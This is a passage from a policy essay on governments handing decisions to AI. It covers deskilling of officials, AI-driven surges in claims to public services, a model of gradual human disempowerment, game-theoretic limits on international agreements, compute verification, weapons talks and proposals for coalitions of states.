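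Airlines also worry that people lose skills they leave to machines, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. If officials worked without AI for one day a month, this would take up about 5 per cent of their working time. Training new officials is a bigger problem, because they learn by drafting letters and checking figures, and a ministry would give that work to AI first. A state that wanted to keep humans governing would have to keep paying beginners to do some of this work more slowly than a machine.

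Legislatures and courts need advice from people who don't work for the ministry or its AI supplier. The United States Congress created its own budget office in 1974, during a dispute with President Nixon over spending. The office costs about $70 million a year, out of a federal budget of several trillion dollars. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year. Nobody has measured how well such offices would catch an AI system's mistakes, so the case for them rests on experience with human ministries.

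Courts without such advice tend to rely on the judge's discretion. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided they received written warnings about its flaws. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that there is no reason to use a program that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway. If the program does change sentences, warnings don't make it accurate. An expert working for the court could have tested it, but only with a legal power to examine the formula, which the company kept secret.

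Appeals depend on records. When Dutch parents asked for their files, some received pages that the tax authority had almost entirely blacked out. A useful record would contain the data the system used, the version that was running, what it recommended and why an official agreed. Storing all this is cheap, but if people appealed 2 per cent of 200,000 monthly changes and each appeal took three hours, the ministry would need more than 80 extra staff to answer them. Publishing the rulings would reduce this work over time, because a single ruling could settle thousands of similar cases, as Carney's might have done.

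Finally, a government must be able to turn the system off and still pay people. Michigan abandoned a $47 million system for detecting unemployment fraud after finding that 93 per cent of its accusations were false, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*. The state paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and another $78 million for a new system. Costs like these give a ministry a strong reason to keep a bad system running.

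Criminals encrypted the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, forcing it to shut down its systems without preparation. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months. A ministry that had practised working without AI would probably cope better. It could shut its AI down for two days a year and check whether pensions still went out. Such drills disrupt services, and politicians dislike being responsible for deliberate delays.

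Governments could make some of these conditions part of the decision to adopt AI. Green proposes that before using a system, an agency should have to publish evidence that its officials can oversee it effectively, and should also have to win public approval. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to review each use within two years of its start and end any use whose benefits no longer clearly outweigh its harms. Both proposals would make the agency justify the system, rather than leaving citizens to prove it wrong as Robodebt did.

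### When other people's AI floods the office

A government that keeps its officials may still find that they can't cope, because the public has started using AI. Someone who once gave up on a 20-page form can now have a chatbot fill it in. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services strained by longer or more numerous requests that people made with AI. They examined 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and found 84 potential cases across 11 of those countries.

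A case counted only if officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI, and officials did so in 58 cases. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people submitted AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits. Most users seem to have acted in good faith, and in 87 per cent of cases the AI only wrote text that a person then submitted.

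The evidence doesn't prove that AI caused these surges. Only 25 of the cases include figures on the volume of requests, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues also used AI to gather the cases, although a person checked each one. On the other hand, they probably missed many surges that no official had publicly blamed on AI.

Even a moderate surge in claims can overwhelm an office already working at capacity. If the office can decide 1,000 claims a month and the number it receives rises by 55 per cent, 6,600 claims will be waiting after a year. If each claim also takes twice as long to read, the office needs about three times as many staff to keep up.

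A government can try to reduce demand or increase its capacity. The quickest method is to make applying harder, for example with fees, limits on the number of requests or in-person appointments. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their IP addresses. These measures usually work, but they are more likely to deter poor people and those who struggle with computers. A government could also cut the benefit itself, which needs legislation and hurts people who were entitled to it.

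A government could also redesign the service with structured forms and digital identity checks, so that people can't submit thousands of pages or apply 50 times. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing for this early, because large projects can take years. The remaining option is to process the requests with AI. Governments introduced AI tools explicitly in response to the surge in 21 of the 84 cases, more often than they made applying harder (14) or redesigned the service (13).

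Nearly all of these tools handle a single step, such as sorting public comments, so officials still decide. But a human-run office can automate just to shorten its queues, even without pressure from a foreign rival or its own minister. Schmitz and colleagues don't expect services to collapse. Hiring more staff would also keep people in charge, if the legislature would pay for them.

### When deliberation looks like a bottleneck

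*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how such changes could add up. Once AI can allocate money quickly, officials' deliberation looks too slow, so institutions bypass them. The officials then get less practice, and the experts among them leave. As they become worse at the job, bypassing them again becomes easier to justify. Visible crises speed this up by taking money from offices that work on slower problems. Elections and votes continue, but eventually nobody has the knowledge to contest what the AI systems recommend.

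In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Allowing people to challenge decisions and protecting some attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years. These dates come from the model's assumptions, not from data on a real government. The individual steps are more plausible, since skills do fade and Robodebt did remove a check to save officials' time. But Australia and the Netherlands both reversed course, which an irreversible process wouldn't allow, though their courts and parliaments still worked largely without AI at the time.

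Parliaments and courts have survived centuries of government complaints about their slowness, partly because the people who want speed usually can't remove them alone. Sahoo suggests protecting expertise in the same way, with budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority could change, and requiring human deliberation on the most important decisions even where AI would be faster. Protected budgets would waste money in some years, and mandatory deliberation could become a formality unless officials had to write down an alternative they had considered and why they rejected it.

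Dividing power among several governments would also help. Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms*, an article about who should regulate AI in the United States, that "too little friction can be as dangerous as too much". If 16 regions each run their own benefits office and one hands its decisions to AI, the other 15 still have people who know how to do the work. They could lend staff to the automated region if its system failed, and auditors could compare that region's mistakes with theirs. But voters would also compare waiting times, and if the automated region had the shortest, they might want other regions to automate too.

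## Can states agree to limit delegation?

A national parliament could stop its regions from automating their benefits offices in a race for shorter queues, but no authority above states could stop a similar race between governments. States would have to agree to keep humans in charge, and each would have a reason to break the agreement.

Game theorists call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two rival states each choose whether to delegate their main decisions to AI. If both keep humans in charge, each gets 3 points a year. If one delegates alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage and both lose human government, so each gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a state scores more by delegating, so both end up with 1 although both would prefer 3.

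They can do better if they face the same choice every year, because each can threaten to delegate permanently once it finds that the other has. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile if

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

*T* is what a state gets each year while it delegates alone (5 here), *R* is what each gets while both keep humans in charge (3), and *P* is what each gets once both delegate (1). *k* is the number of years before the rival finds out. *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much a government values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It is low if leaders expect to lose office soon or expect the agreement to collapse anyway.

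A state that cheats gains *T* − *R* in each of the first *k* years and loses *R* − *P* in every year after that. The condition holds when the losses outweigh the gains. With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.5, so *δ* must be at least 0.50 if the rival finds out after one year, and at least 0.84 if the rival takes four years.

| What a state gets by delegating alone (*T*) | Required *δ* if the rival finds out after 1 year | After 4 years | After 14 years |
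|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

*T* probably rises as AI improves, so an agreement could fail after a new generation of models even if no government's intentions had changed. The condition also assumes that a state that cheats drops back to 1 point once its rival responds. If delegating alone for four years gave it a lasting lead worth 3.5 points a year, the right-hand side would be 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, and no government could be patient enough.

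But the temptation to cheat may be weaker. If AI systems made enough serious mistakes, a state that delegated alone might get only 2 points and would have no reason to cheat. States would then mainly need to reassure one another, so that none delegated out of fear that others would.

### How would anyone know who made a decision?

Detection may take even longer than four years, because a minister's signature looks the same whether or not she weighed the options. In war, too, public information doesn't always establish how large a part people played in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

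In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Two of his answers apply here. States have private information and reasons to lie about it, and they can't bind themselves to keep a promise that may later become inconvenient.

A state that had secretly delegated decisions to AI would insist that its officials still made them all, so that its rivals wouldn't delegate too. A state that kept humans in charge might exaggerate how automatic its missile defences were, to look more dangerous. Even a government that was honest about its current practice would struggle to convince anyone that its successors would keep humans in charge, or that it would do so itself after a breakthrough in AI.

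The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. An international convention banned such weapons from 1975 but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and went on to expand a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, according to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025). Western governments became suspicious after an accident released anthrax in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only when a scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the ban took effect. Delegating decisions to AI would probably be easier to hide, because it needs much less than the laboratories, factories and thousands of staff that the weapons programme required.

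Inspectors could choose 20 important recent decisions at random and ask the officials responsible to explain each one and describe an alternative. If 10 per cent of a government's important decisions were understood by nobody, the inspectors would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one. Timestamps would also help, since a ministry that settles 500 complicated cases within a minute of receiving them can't have left them to people.

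But a government could coach its officials, and few would let foreigners ask how they chose military targets or negotiating positions. A state that honestly kept humans in charge would have secrets too, so refusing to answer would prove little. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if it is possible, might make coordination easier. Until then, the best evidence may come from unhappy officials, as it did in 1989, but a state that delegates decisions to AI has fewer of them.

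### Is computing power easier to check?

Chips are much easier to observe than decisions, because few companies make the best ones and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a large language model, proposes a way to check what the chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that every snapshot came from a declared training run. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so inspecting even a small sample would probably catch an undeclared run.

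This could verify a limit on training powerful models, but not a limit on what governments let those models decide. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an AI system produces 100,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 75,000 words, for each of 200,000 decisions a month. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, eight chips would be enough. A state could hide eight chips in a basement, or run them openly and claim they were being used to draft letters.

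Limits on training could still help indirectly, by keeping *T* low. If no state has AI much better than its officials, a state that delegates alone gains little. In the table, reducing *T* from 9 to 3.5 lowers the required *δ* from 0.93 to 0.67 when detection takes four years. States worried about delegation might therefore make more progress by negotiating over chips, which they can count, than over whether AI runs a ministry.

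### Promises about nuclear weapons and war

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise to reserve a decision for humans in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no inspections or penalties. It was probably also an easy promise for countries confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

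Most nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a rule from outside. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it, though the American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Those three may have objected to the resolution's scope, which goes well beyond the final decision to launch. Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

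Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further in conversation when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued that day promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and doesn't mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

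A holdout couldn't safely rely on Bessent's wording, because a general who gives the order after an AI system has chosen the plan, targets and timing is still "involved", and it isn't clear which operations count as major. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Reporters asked Trump what the minimal safety measures he and Xi favoured would involve, and he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

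Whether the promise had any effect would depend on those definitions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He also said that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. That aim gives the army a strong reason to interpret any limit loosely.

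### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Most governments want rules for such weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on them, but it provided only for consultations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

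The dissenters are few but important, because they include states that build the weapons. When the same committee first voted on the subject, in 2023, Russia and India voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

States hold formal talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail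 to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The experts who will draft the text can still recommend a binding protocol.

The convention works by consensus, which gives each member a veto much like the one that paralysed the Polish Sejm. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one would block it.

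Supporters of a limit on delegation could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did. More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided they might need mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025, and Finland and Poland left early the next year. A treaty signed only by states that keep humans governing would face the same risk, since the members closest to a threatening rival would have the most reason to leave.

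Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only a small part of what a government decides. The nearest equivalent for civil administration is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It requires parties to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, the separation of powers and the independence of judges, but it doesn't reserve particular decisions for people. It also excludes national defence.

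### What the US-China dialogue commits anyone to

When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold another round of dialogue by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements. Neither government agreed to limit anything it does with AI. They had already held a first session during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

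Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Such an exchange would not oblige either side to adopt the practices.

The incident channel is more concrete, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital. Sharing such incidents could prevent a war that neither side wanted. But the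 channel wouldn't reveal that a finance ministry had stopped questioning its AI system, because nothing would have gone visibly wrong.

Regular contact between technical staff might eventually make inspections easier to negotiate, but for now the prospects look poor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which the two countries would have to monitor together under an agreement on computing power. Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

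### Could holdouts form a coalition?

States that want to keep humans governing can form a coalition without their rivals' agreement. Members could trade freely, defend each other and share AI systems, so that none had to delegate to keep up. A large enough coalition could also discourage other states from delegating by excluding those that do from its market.

Suppose delegation would raise a country's income by a share *g*, and losing all foreign trade would cut it by a share *L*. If the coalition accounts for a share *s* of the country's trade, and losses are proportional to the trade lost, exclusion costs the country more than delegation gains when

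*s* > *g* / *L*

If delegation adds 2 per cent to a country's income and losing all trade would cost it 20 per cent, the coalition needs to account for only a tenth of the country's trade to cancel the gain. The United States depends much less on trade, and estimates of its total gains from trade range from about 2 to 8 per cent of GDP. If the figure is 5 per cent, the coalition would need to account for two-fifths of American trade. If delegation added more than 5 per cent, the United States would still come out ahead after losing all its trade. The formula also exaggerates the coalition's power, since a country that loses one customer can usually find others.

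The European Union accounts for a little under a fifth of American trade in goods and about two-fifths of Turkey's exports. Alone, it could probably influence Turkey's choice but not America's. If Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain joined it, the group would account for just over two-fifths of American trade in goods. But Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, and few people in Washington would believe a Canadian threat to give up that trade.

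The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his simulations, voluntary agreements without penalties collapsed, whereas a modest tariff on non-members sustained a large club. Governments can measure a country's emissions reasonably well, but a coalition against delegation would have to agree which states are delegating before customs officers could apply a tariff to their goods.

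The EU has some unusual advantages as the core of such a coalition. Besides its large market and ASML's chip-printing machines, it has courts that can overrule and fine member governments, and auditors who already examine how those governments spend EU money. A member that secretly broke a rule on human control would probably be caught sooner than a great power that broke a treaty, which would keep *k* small. The EU could also extend the rule to candidate countries, for example by requiring Albania to let an official reverse any award Diella recommends.

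The EU could provide the coalition's market and courts, but its foreign policy is weak and at present it couldn't provide the coalition's defence. Foreign policy decisions generally require unanimity, so a rival that delegates to AI could block one by winning over a single government. France is the only member with nuclear weapons, and the others couldn't be sure it would protect them. Much of the EU's public administration also runs on American software. The EU has postponed its own rules on human oversight and has never adopted the aim of keeping humans in charge of government.

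Several proposals would have middle powers (countries such as Canada or South Korea that have influence but can't dominate) pool their resources. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that shared investment in resilience is cheaper than each country building its own fortress. He wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate on AI so they wouldn't have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together.

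Sharing a computing system could save states a lot of money. A €20 billion project would cost a country with a €500 billion economy 4 per cent of a year's output, but the EU as a whole only about 0.1 per cent. However, these proposals are about independence from foreign suppliers, not about who makes a government's decisions, so members could use the shared system to delegate as fast as any other state. A coalition of holdouts would have to add a rule against that, and perhaps cut off members that broke it.

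### The danger of a strong enforcer

A powerful international body could solve the problem of cheating more completely. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would reduce competition between great powers, including over AI, and help states solve collective problems by penalising those that refuse to cooperate. They cite the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who considers a world state inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. That would be too late to help a state that keeps humans in charge and has to survive the next thirty years.

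A body strong enough to stop the United States or China from delegating would also be strong enough to do almost anything else. To find out who really made each government's decisions, it would need access to their files, computers and officials, which would give it plenty of material for blackmail. If a small group took control of it, there might be no independent state left to resist them or give refuge to their opponents. Checking the decisions of nearly 200 governments would also take a lot of work, so the inspectors would be tempted to leave it to AI.

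Jebari and Adler also describe an alternative from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who wrote mainly about nuclear weapons. He would restrain the most destructive weapons by making their use depend on several separate authorities, without merging countries into one state. States could apply the same idea to limits on AI, for example by having one body inspect, another judge the evidence and a third authorise penalties.

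The number of authorities that must agree to a penalty greatly affects how often the system fails. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being controlled by someone who wants to abuse the system and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a justified penalty. If all five must agree, an abuse gets through only once in 100,000 cases, but at least one authority blocks 41 per cent of justified penalties. If three of the five are enough, each kind of failure happens in slightly under 1 per cent of cases. This assumes that the authorities fail independently, which they wouldn't if one great power paid for all of them. A majority rule would also require great powers to accept being outvoted, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council have never given up their vetoes.
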